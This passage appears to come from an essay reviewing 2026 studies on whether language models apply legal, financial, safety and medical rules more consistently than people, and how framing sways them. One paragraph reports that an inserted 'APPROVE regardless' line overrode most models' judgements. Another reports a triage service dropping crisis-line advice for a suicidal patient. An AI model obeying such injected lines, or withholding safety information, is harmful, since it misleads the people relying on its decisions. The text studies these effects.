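### A car accident in two states

The second comparison uses the more ordinary question of which state's law governs a claim over a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide such a case. Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favors the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both parties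 lived. The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 and several other models. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, the shares of decisions that followed the law were:

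| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

*OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* notes that the judges did about as well as a coin toss. The gap between them and GPT-5 is statistically significant, but the two weakest models did no better than the judges, so the advantage doesn't hold for every model. A score of 50% can come from perfect consistency rather than guesswork. If half the cases were in Wyoming and the two states' approaches always gave different answers, a model that applied Wyoming's rule to every case would score exactly 50%.

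The 100% and 52% scores are only partly comparable, because GPT-5 answered repeatedly while each judge decided only one version of the case. The 52% therefore reflects differences between 61 people and doesn't show how often any one of them would contradict an earlier decision. For someone who can't choose the judge, differences between judges matter just as much as one judge's inconsistency, and replacing many judges with one model would remove them.

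The judges also worked alone and under time pressure, on a question their law clerks would normally research. GPT-5 was no better than they were at ignoring sympathy, because neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party. Of these two experiments, only the war-crimes appeal showed an irrelevant detail swaying people but not a model.

### Emotional stories and fixed limits

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested that kind of influence on a larger scale. They wrote nine cases, three each on grade appeals, loan applications and emergency patients waiting for treatment. Each case came with written rules that determined the right answer. In one, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the lender requires at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse.

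Each case appeared in three conditions:

- **Emotional story.** The applicant describes insecure housing and personal danger. The score is still 672, and the decision should still be to refuse.
- **Neutral text.** A passage about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden, replaces the story. Its length is within 10% of the story's, so a longer prompt can't explain any difference.
- **Relevant change.** The score rises to 700, and the decision should change to approval.

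Three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles brought the total to 162 prompts. Chun and Elkins submitted them repeatedly to eight models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They collected 16,564 usable replies at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some random variation.

The emotional stories lowered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral text, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Chun and Elkins convert such differences into Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions:

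h = |2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. Their result was 0.003, while they give a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for framing effects in people. Starting from an approval rate of 34%, an effect of 0.003 would raise it to 34.1%. An effect of 0.3 would raise it to 49%, and one of 0.8 to 73%.

An obvious explanation is that the prompts told the models to disregard the stories. Chun and Elkins therefore removed that instruction, moved the stories in among the facts, and tried several other variations:

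| Variation | Change in approval rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction about the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Story among the facts, no rule against using it | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Unusual limits, such as a credit score of 723 | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |
| More persuasive stories written by another model | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
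| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |
| Three cases with ambiguous criteria | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Chun and Elkins treat anything within three points as negligible in practice, and every estimate falls within that margin. Several of the intervals extend well beyond it, though, so those smaller trials can't exclude a meaningful effect. The models also decided every case with an unusual limit correctly, so they weren't just repeating answers they had memorised for familiar limits.

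The clearest sign of weakness was in the ambiguous cases. In one, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so the effect may not be real. If it is, how evenly the models apply a rule depends on how precise the rule is.

### What the average leaves out

Cohen's h measures whether decisions shift in one direction on average. If a story turned ten refusals into approvals and ten approvals into refusals, h would be zero. Chun and Elkins also paired replies to the emotional story with replies to the neutral text, and the decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 pairs, or 2.9%. The changes went in both directions almost equally, so they probably reflect random sampling more than the stories. They would still matter in safety work, because a 2.9% rate of dangerous failure would meet only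 the weakest level of IEC 61508.

In the control with a relevant change, the models made the decision that the new facts required 82.2% of the time, a weaker result than the headline one. They did so in 97% to 100% of the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals that required them to judge whether the documents were good enough. Chun and Elkins attribute the failures to difficulty in interpreting those rules, and the pattern supports this explanation. The models were therefore most dependable at comparing a number with a limit, which a one-line program can do perfectly. A language model is useful for tasks that the program can't do, such as reading the documents, but the evidence that it does those tasks consistently is weaker.

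A blunt instruction had far more effect than any story. When Chun and Elkins inserted "APPROVE regardless" before the description of the model's role, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Seven of the eight models complied substantially. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B approved every case, while Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Developers normally put their instructions in that position, so obeying the line isn't necessarily a fault. But it means the models that complied apply a rule evenly only if nobody with access to the prompt tells them otherwise.

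These results are hard to reconcile with the sycophancy described earlier. One possible explanation is that the emotional stories came from an applicant, whom the model was judging, while sycophancy is directed at the user, whom the model has learned to please. Chun and Elkins also tested stories that applied authority or social pressure, which raised approvals by only 0.3 points, though with an interval of about seven points either way. But they didn't test a loan officer who tells the model which answer they expect. In a plant, the person who describes the hazard to the model often wants a particular verdict.

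### How good the human comparison is

Chun and Elkins didn't give their nine cases to people. Their range of 0.3 to 0.8 comes from earlier research, including studies of gain and loss wording. They think the closest parallel is a review of 48 studies in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence. The effect in that review was between 0.30 and 0.45.

That parallel is imperfect. A juror who can't forget a recording that the court excluded because the police made it unlawfully has broken an instruction, but the recording is still real evidence of guilt. Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to contain no information relevant to the decision. Jurors also weigh a whole trial, while the mortgage case only requires checking whether 672 is less than 680, and a loan officer with the rule on the desk might get that right nearly every time.

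Chun and Elkins reply that uncertainty about the human figure could not close the gap, since even an effect of 0.2 in people would be about 60 times larger than the models'. But nobody has measured whether people show such an effect on cases with a fixed limit, so this reply is not yet convincing. They call a study of people on the same cases the most important next step. The experiment is strong evidence that models resist emotional stories under clear rules, but until someone does that study, it only weakly supports the claim that people wouldn't.

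### Rules whose wording and purpose conflict

A clear rule can still lead to a result that the people who wrote it didn't want. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) uses such cases to test whether models apply rules the way people do. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and a badly behaved monkey does the reverse. In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models judged whether the rule had been broken in 16 such cases. Some cases came from published research, and the researchers wrote others after the models' training had ended.

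Both a rule's wording and its purpose influenced the models' judgements, as they did people's, in new cases as well as old ones. The models' answers varied less than people's, with standard deviations between 0.57 and 0.70, compared with 1.16 for people, even though Nunes and colleagues had set each model's temperature to match human variation as closely as possible. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four models.

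Another result is less favourable to the models. The new cases had the same structure as the published ones but different details, and people gave slightly less weight to the rule's wording in them, while the models gave considerably less. This can't count as a framing effect, because a guide dog isn't strictly equivalent to a "service dog", or a monkey to a parrot.

Models behave differently when asked directly about fairness. Another study compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when the prompt told them to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when it told them to do justice. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because considering a rule's purpose is part of interpreting it, while fairness may be a reason to set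 the rule aside. A model may be good at interpreting rules by their purpose but leave it entirely to whoever writes the prompt to decide whether fairness should override them.

### Machinery risk and hazard analysis

Safety engineering has its own written rules, and one of them has served as a test for language models. ISO 13849, an international standard for machinery, determines how dependable a protective function such as an emergency stop must be. The designer answers three questions about the hazard:

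- Would the injury be slight or serious?
- Is anyone exposed to the hazard rarely or often?
- Can people usually avoid the harm, or hardly ever?

The answers give a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level starts at a and rises two steps if the injury could be serious, one if exposure is frequent, and one more if people can hardly avoid the harm. A press therefore requires level e if it could crush a hand, an operator reaches into it all day, and it closes too fast to escape.

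Researchers tested six reasoning models from 2025 on two sets of 100 hazards. The first set described hazards in the terms of the ISO 13849 standard. In the second, a safety engineer described the same factors in workshop language, for example by mentioning short, repeated stops near a moving part. With the standard's rules in the prompt, the models classified about 99% or more of the first set correctly. Without the rules, but with instructions to reason step by step, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini.

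Everyday wording made the task harder, and with neither rules nor guidance, several models judged only 55% to 60% of the engineer's descriptions correctly. Supplying the rules restored much of the lost accuracy and was more dependable than asking for step-by-step reasoning. Adding descriptions of similar hazards as examples made some models more accurate and others less so, with DeepSeek's reasoning model falling to about 72%. Models sometimes copied a feature from an example into the case they were judging. For instance, if people in the example could hardly avoid the harm, a model might treat the new hazard the same way and set the level too high.

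These results support the narrower claim that models can apply a written safety rule very accurately. They also show that accuracy depends heavily on supplying the rule and on how the case is worded. The researchers recommend using the model to extract the three answers and then computing the level from the standard, which is a form of the canonical restatement described earlier. Repeated runs differed by three to five percentage points, even though random sampling was switched off where the model allowed it.

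The test can't show whether models are more consistent than engineers, because no engineers took it. It also had an answer key, whereas in a real factory two competent designers can disagree about whether an operator's exposure counts as frequent. Such disagreements may cause most of the inconsistency in human assessments. A fair comparison would have several engineers and several runs of a model assess the same undocumented machine.

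Full hazard analysis is even less like applying a fixed rule. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst works out how each command in a system could become dangerous, for instance by coming too late or stopping too soon. In a trial on a car's braking system, ChatGPT did poorly with simple prompts, but it identified hazards about as well as experts when it had prompts designed for STPA and people overseeing it. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) leaves even more to the analyst, who looks for ordinary variations in people's and machines' work that could combine to cause an accident. Two good analyses of the same plant may list different hazards, so a comparison between a model and experts would have to count the hazards each missed as well as how often they agreed.

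### When discretion is a virtue

Greater consistency isn't always an improvement. Posner and Saran, quoted in Norton and Rapoport (2025), call the human judges' apparent weakness a strength. Judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and the law often gives them this freedom deliberately, as South Dakota's standard does. According to Computertrends, Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the judges marked wrong in the experiment may have been using discretion that the standard allowed.

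In the notation from the beginning, people who disagree about discretion disagree about which facts belong in x. If a defendant's character is irrelevant, a judge who responds to it is biased, but if it bears on what would be just, a model that ignores it has missed a relevant fact. A judge's 52% and a model's 100% can't settle this disagreement, because calculating either score requires first deciding which facts belong in x.

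Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that some judgments can't be turned into computations because the values behind the rules are in dispute. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes their three kinds of hard case. Novel cases present facts that lawmakers didn't foresee. In imprecise cases, even agreed facts don't determine which side of the legal line a case falls on. Incommensurable cases require a choice between values that have no common scale.

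Safety analysis has all three. A new battery chemistry may fail in ways that no standard anticipated, a rule may require "adequate" ventilation without giving a figure, and an emergency vent may protect workers by exposing neighbours. But many safety decisions are more like the mortgage case than a war-crimes appeal, because engineers have already turned the disputed judgement into a limit. An inspector who feels sorry for a struggling plant owner shouldn't pass a pipe thinner than the limit.

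Discretion is also easier to defend when it adds caution than when it removes it. For example, an inspector might condemn a vessel that meets every written limit because it makes an unfamiliar noise. An organisation can preserve this freedom by having a model or a program apply the minimum requirements uniformly, while letting people add to them but never waive them. This makes decisions somewhat less even across cases, and the harm is mostly unnecessary shutdowns. It doesn't work where stopping is dangerous, as in flight or surgery.

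### Posner's own doubts

Eric Posner doesn't conclude that models should replace judges, and he gave three main obstacles to doing so. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he compared the models' formalism to that of law students and asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

One objection is that models can't reliably explain themselves. They produce plausible legal arguments, but these may not be what led to the decision. This is a serious objection in safety work, where a reviewer needs to know which facts the verdict depended on. But it applies to people too. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges' written reasons didn't reveal what had influenced them. Researchers found out what had only by varying the case, which they can do far more cheaply and often with a model.

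Another obstacle is that judges work within institutions. Courts have hierarchies, deal with other courts and respond to political and social pressure, and Posner thinks an artificial system would have difficulty reproducing this. Engineers similarly work with colleagues, regulators and plant staff. An experiment that isolates one expert for 50 minutes therefore doesn't measure the whole human system. But adding people doesn't guarantee much improvement. If each of three judges independently follows the law 52% of the time, their majority does so only 53% of the time. Review helps when it brings in something new, such as a clerk's research, the other party's argument or a second look at the equipment.

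The third is what Posner calls the paradox of the official story. Models learn law from published opinions, which give the formal reasons for decisions and may leave out the real ones. A model can therefore reproduce what judges write without learning how they decide. This is partly an advantage for anyone who wants written rules applied evenly, since the official story describes what should happen under those rules. But accident reports and safety manuals also leave out informal practice. An experienced operator may know that a valve sticks in cold weather although no document mentions it, and a model that applied the manual perfectly would miss this every time.

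### One model in many places

A widely used model can repeat the same error everywhere, whereas experts' errors vary from person to person. If a hundred plants each ask their own engineer about an unusual weld, some will probably get the right answer. If they all ask the same model, they will all be right or all be wrong, apart from run-to-run variation. Strictly speaking, the model is applying its rule evenly, but a single mistake then affects every plant. Once someone finds the mistake, though, a developer can correct it for all the plants together, which is much faster than retraining a hundred engineers.

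Using several different models spreads the risk but makes the results uneven again. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five leading models gave 158,388 pieces of advice on a classic question in contract law: whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity if compensation would leave the other party no worse off. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Each model was more uniform than most groups of people would be, but a client's advice depended almost entirely on which model the adviser chose.

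No rule determined the answer to that question, so the models had to supply their own principles, and they chose opposite ones. When South Dakota's experimenters had specified what the law required, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed in every case. If an organisation leaves a criterion unstated, replacing one model with another can therefore reverse a whole class of verdicts at once.

Comparing people with models may also become harder. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI tools without always saying so. Once engineers do the same, a human reviewer's agreement with a model will be weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have consulted the same model.

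## Does advice change when the same facts are worded differently?

Chun and Elkins added irrelevant emotional stories to a case but did not change the decisive numbers. Framing is a more direct test of consistency because it changes how the facts themselves are worded. Researchers ran several large framing experiments in 2026, and their results conflict. In one, seven models changed their advice in about a third of cases when a 60% chance of success was reworded as a 40% chance of failure. In another, rewording gains as losses made almost no difference to models that reason before they answer.

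### Advice on uncertain decisions

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark of 240 scenarios, 60 each on healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In each, someone is considering a step with serious consequences, such as starting a treatment, signing a settlement, or investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup.

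Each scenario is written with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts. The gain wording might give a "60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the matching loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. The neutral wording states the estimated probability of a positive outcome. All three end with the question "What should I do?" Two people checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision and that neither added any other slant.

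Seven models answered each prompt separately, at temperature zero. Each answer had to include a recommendation of "yes", "no" or "uncertain", a risk rating from 1 to 5 and a brief explanation. The gain and loss wordings led to different recommendations in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%).

The advice switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). In 1,301 comparisons the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said "no" under the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two patterns account for 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always more cautious under the loss wording. The loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 when it was 80%.

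Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced each reply. They also thought the replies to the loss wording made the step sound riskier, scoring them 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the other wording.

A change between "yes" and "uncertain" can matter a great deal in safety work. If an engineer asks whether to restart a plant, "uncertain" should lead to more checks, while "yes" may lead straight to a restart.

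| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average. The other six changed their recommendations about 27% of the time on average, and even the most consistent did so more than one time in five.

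Some of these changes are run-to-run variation, which occurs in commercial services even at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation by rewriting 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and submitting each prompt three times to three of the models. Replies to the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while replies to the gain wording disagreed with replies to the loss wording 34.3% of the time, so most of the effect came from the framing.

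### Restating the probabilities

On the same 32 scenarios, the researchers tried a form of canonical restatement, replacing both wordings with a single sentence that gave a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of none. The rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the model now received the same prompt twice. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% that repeated prompts produce anyway. The experiment confirms only that restatement works when it is done perfectly, as it was here by a template.

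Zhang and colleagues couldn't check whether the steadier advice was also better, because most of the scenarios have no right answer.

Their other remedy, which is more informative about the models themselves, kept the original wording but instructed the model to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. Recommendations still changed in 22.8% of comparisons. If about seven points of that are run-to-run variation, well over half of the framing effect remained despite the instruction.

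### Gambles with a computable answer

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, reached a more encouraging result with a narrower task. They asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between two gambles. One option might be a 70% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, which is worth $70 on average. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. They used only three basic pairs of gambles, but they varied the order of the options, presented them as gains or losses, and sometimes asked for an explanation. Each model answered every version ten times.

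The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as the imaginary agent would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Reordering the options or switching between gains and losses had little effect on them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5, and both changes affected them strongly. People's correlations were closer to those of the reasoning models, and people were less sensitive to the switch between gains and losses than the conversational models were.

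The measure needs a closer look. Ge and colleagues define consistency between frames as

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. A perfect score therefore requires the model to reverse its choice between the two versions. That makes sense if the loss version turns every win into a loss of the same size. Someone who prefers a 70% chance of winning $100 to a certain $60 because it pays more on average should prefer losing a certain $60 to a 70% chance of losing $100. This tests whether a model applies one principle to both gains and losses, which is part of analytical consistency. But winning and losing money are different facts, so the test doesn't directly show whether a model recognises two descriptions of the same fact.

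Comparisons between open models suggest that training can make a model somewhat more consistent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. Other pairs showed the same pattern.

One change of presentation affected every model. Instead of stating the probabilities, the researchers showed a list of past results, such as 20 plays of which 15 had paid $100. The leading reasoning models changed their choices moderately, and most of the open models changed theirs a lot. An engineer could likewise give a model either a failure rate or a test log. The two presentations aren't quite equivalent, though, because 15 wins in 20 plays suggest a 75% chance but leave some doubt about the true rate.

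### Why both results can be true

The choice of models can't explain the whole conflict, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both experiments. Framing barely affected its choices between gambles, but it changed its advice in a third of comparisons on FrameBench-HPS. GPT-5 also changed its advice in a third of those comparisons, while its close successor GPT-5.1 was among the most consistent models on the gambles. The experiments also used different questions and allowed different answers.

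| | Ge and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two gambles | Advise someone on a serious decision |
| Best answer | Follows from the payoffs and probabilities, if the aim is the highest average payoff | Depends on stakes and preferences that the prompt mostly leaves out |
| Permitted answers | One gamble or the other | "Yes", "no" or "uncertain" |
| Models | 20, from both groups | Seven, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

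The task probably matters most. A model that works through a gamble can reduce any description of it to the same average payoff and choose on that basis. When the question is whether to invest $8,000 in a friend's startup, the model can work out that a 40% chance of failure is a 60% chance of success, but the prompt doesn't state how much the investment might return or how badly the person would miss the money. As in Venugopal's scholarship example, the model has to supply the missing criterion, and the wording can influence which one it chooses.

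The number of answers that change also depends on which answers are permitted. Three possible answers have two boundaries, between "yes" and "uncertain" and between "uncertain" and "no". A small shift towards caution will often move a case across one boundary but rarely across both, which is the pattern on FrameBench-HPS. With only two possible answers, the same shift changes the answer only if the case was already close to the single boundary.

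Rewording a problem can change the probabilities a model assigns to two options while barely changing which one it chooses. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to Jev, an unusual model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. Jev chose the certain option every time under the gain wording and 97% of the time under the loss wording, but the loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an adapted version of the problem, the loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points and didn't change Jev's choices at all. Jev would therefore look almost perfectly consistent in a system that used only its choices, but not in one that acted on its probabilities. Similarly, ten runs of each prompt in the experiment with gambles would reveal a large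 shift in a model's choices but could miss a small one.

Restricting a model to two answers doesn't by itself remove framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) had six models answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The four scenarios followed the pattern of the disease problem, with 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, while the risky one saved everything or nothing. When the prompt described losses instead of gains, the share choosing the safe option fell for every model, with the smallest drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash (27 percentage points) and the largest for Llama 4 Maverick (79).

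Reasoning before answering therefore seems to make a large difference when a model must pick one of two options. A voting experiment with 82 models had a similar result. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked each model to imagine that everyone alive must choose option A or B. One prompt emphasised personal survival and said that anyone who chose A would live, while anyone who chose B would die if fewer than half of people chose B. The other emphasised the group and said that if most people chose A, those who chose B would die, but if most chose B, everyone would live. Models picked B in 4.3% of runs with the personal wording and 68.8% with the group wording.

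B's share rose 76 points in runs without visible reasoning, from 5.4% to 81.1%, and 25 points in runs with it, from 0.3% to 25.4%. Even the smaller rise is large. The comparison between the two sets of runs wasn't controlled, since different models may have contributed to each.

The experiments suggest that reasoning removes most of a framing effect when the stated facts determine the answer, and much less when they don't. The result for GPT-5 fits this explanation, but a limit on output length could also have caused it. Zhang and colleagues limited most models to 1,500 tokens, which may have kept GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from reasoning for long. Running the same 240 scenarios with different amounts of reasoning, and with the missing stakes filled in, would distinguish between these explanations.

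### Giving the model more to read

If missing information leaves room for framing, supplying more of it might help. Chandramouli and Gernand tested this by letting the models consult up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered cost, timing, reliability, the worst case and similar points. Counting each topic equally, the gaps between gain and loss wording were:

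| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 points | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The cards usually narrowed the gap but rarely made it negligible. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within ten points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this standard. GPT-4o mini was slightly more sensitive to framing with four cards than with none.

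Even the improvements may not show that the models had become less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they pushed the models towards the safe option under both wordings. With cards, the models chose it at least 96% of the time under the gain wording, so the gap narrowed as they chose it more often under the loss wording. The conditions with cards also used a different prompt format from the one without. A fairer test would balance the cards between the two options.

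Small changes in phrasing also mattered. Without cards, the gap for a single model differed by as much as 50 points between the original scenarios and paraphrases that kept the same numbers and frame. Testing one wording of one scenario therefore does not reliably show how a model will behave.

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students had opened no more than one card, they made the safe choice 19 points less often under the loss wording. But they always saw the gain scenarios first, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics, so the order or the topics may have contributed to the difference.

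### Questions that suggest their own answer

An analyst can also influence a model by asking "Is this a cracked weld?" instead of "What is wrong with this weld?" The facts are the same, but the first question suggests an answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) studied such leading questions in law, medicine and finance, with smaller tests on simulated robots. Specialists in each field decided the right answers.

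In one case, someone who wants to sue a national chain asks which office to name in the claim. The correct category is court procedure. The test includes "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and negative versions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other versions first mention a detail that supports the right or the wrong category. The correct category is the same in every version, although the correct reply is "yes" to some and "no" to others.

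Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters had to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. They were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question named no option. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90% when the question named the right option, and usually fell when it named a wrong one.

Strict accuracy, which requires a correct reply to every version of a question, was far lower:

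| Format | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 52% to 61% | 0% for every model |
| Multiple choice | 48% to 60% | 1.4% to 35.2% |

The zero is weak evidence of inconsistency. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no questions, so even a model that was right 99% of the time would answer all of them correctly in only about half the cases if its errors were independent. These models were barely better than a coin toss on that format. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Errors were concentrated in certain cases, and Phi-4, the best performer, answered every version correctly in more than a third of all cases, compared with about one in five million if its errors had been independent.

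Accuracy also depended on where the suggestion appeared. When a neutral question came with a detail pointing to the wrong option, Mistral 7B was right 85% of the time. When the question itself named the wrong option, its accuracy fell to 28%. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed a much smaller difference, with accuracies of 67% and 61%. An analyst who wants a less biased answer from a model like these should therefore leave a suspected conclusion out of the question.

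Wording also affected actions. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini control a simulated household robot and slanted the instructions for the same tasks in different ways. The model completed a little over half of the work on average, but succeeded under every wording in only 3.7% of episodes.

Leading words have influenced models even in simple arithmetic. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) asked six earlier models to compare quantities such as the hours two people had spent on a job. The models' mistakes tended to match whichever word appeared in the prompt, "more", "less" or "equal". Asking them to reason in writing reduced the problem but didn't always eliminate it.

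### Asking whether someone should not act

Negation is a special case of wording, and engineers use it constantly in safety rules. Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun, who also ran the experiment with emotional stories, tested its effect on ethical judgements. In Elkins and Chun (2026), *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, 23 models said whether they agreed with a proposed decision in 14 dilemmas, such as whether to steal to pay for medical care. Each dilemma had four forms:

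- People should take the action.
- They should not take it.
- They should achieve the goal even if it requires the action.
- They should not achieve the goal if it requires the action.

The researchers converted every reply into support for the action or opposition to it, so disagreeing with "should not" counted as support. A model's score was the gap between its highest and lowest rates of support across the four forms. The average score was 0.52. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, and Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, scored 1.00. Turning on reasoning helped some models more than others, and it lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score from 0.48 to 0.23.

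These scores overstate inconsistency in two ways. First, the score compares the highest and lowest of four noisy results, so with 30 runs per form, a model whose true rate of support for the action was one half under every form would still score about 0.19 on average. Second, the conversion rests on doubtful logic. Somebody who disagrees that a nurse should not break a confidence may think that the nurse is allowed to break it, but not that the nurse should. A person can therefore disagree with both "should" and "should not" and still be consistent.

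Small open models rejected most statements of both kinds, 71% of the "should" statements and 80% of the "should not" ones. They may have been inclined to answer "disagree" regardless of the wording. The US commercial models rejected 75% and 40%, which is closer to what a model with stable views would do. A cleaner test would use rules with no middle ground, such as whether a valve must or must not be open.

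### A bystander's remark and a medical verdict

Safety-critical medical advice from a language model can depend on how someone describes the case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

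In borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 3.3% of replies without such a remark and 13.3% with one. In clear cases the remark had no significant effect. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that doctors accepted. The remark therefore influenced advice mainly where the medical facts allowed more than one reasonable recommendation, as the loss wording seems to have done on FrameBench-HPS.

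More worryingly, the service stopped displaying a message with a crisis line when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the case of a patient who described suicidal thoughts. The message appeared in all 16 versions of the case without the results and in none of the 16 with them. The results had no bearing on the danger, but were cited in one of the service's replies as suggesting no medical cause for the thoughts.

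Consistent errors led to more unsafe advice in this study than inconsistent ones. The service recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 replies about emergencies, and 28 of those concerned a single scenario, a worsening asthma attack. Rewording the question would hardly have exposed this mistake, because the service made it in nearly every version of the question.

The format of the test may have contributed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the study, notes that the service had to answer with one letter and couldn't ask questions. Doctors would often ask for more details before deciding, and if the service could have answered in full, it might have advised a patient to wait but to seek help at once if breathing got worse. The reply argues that the instructions around a case also influence the verdict, so researchers have to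 test them as well as the wording of the case. It doesn't claim that ordinary conversation would solve the problem.

### Whether the wordings are really equivalent

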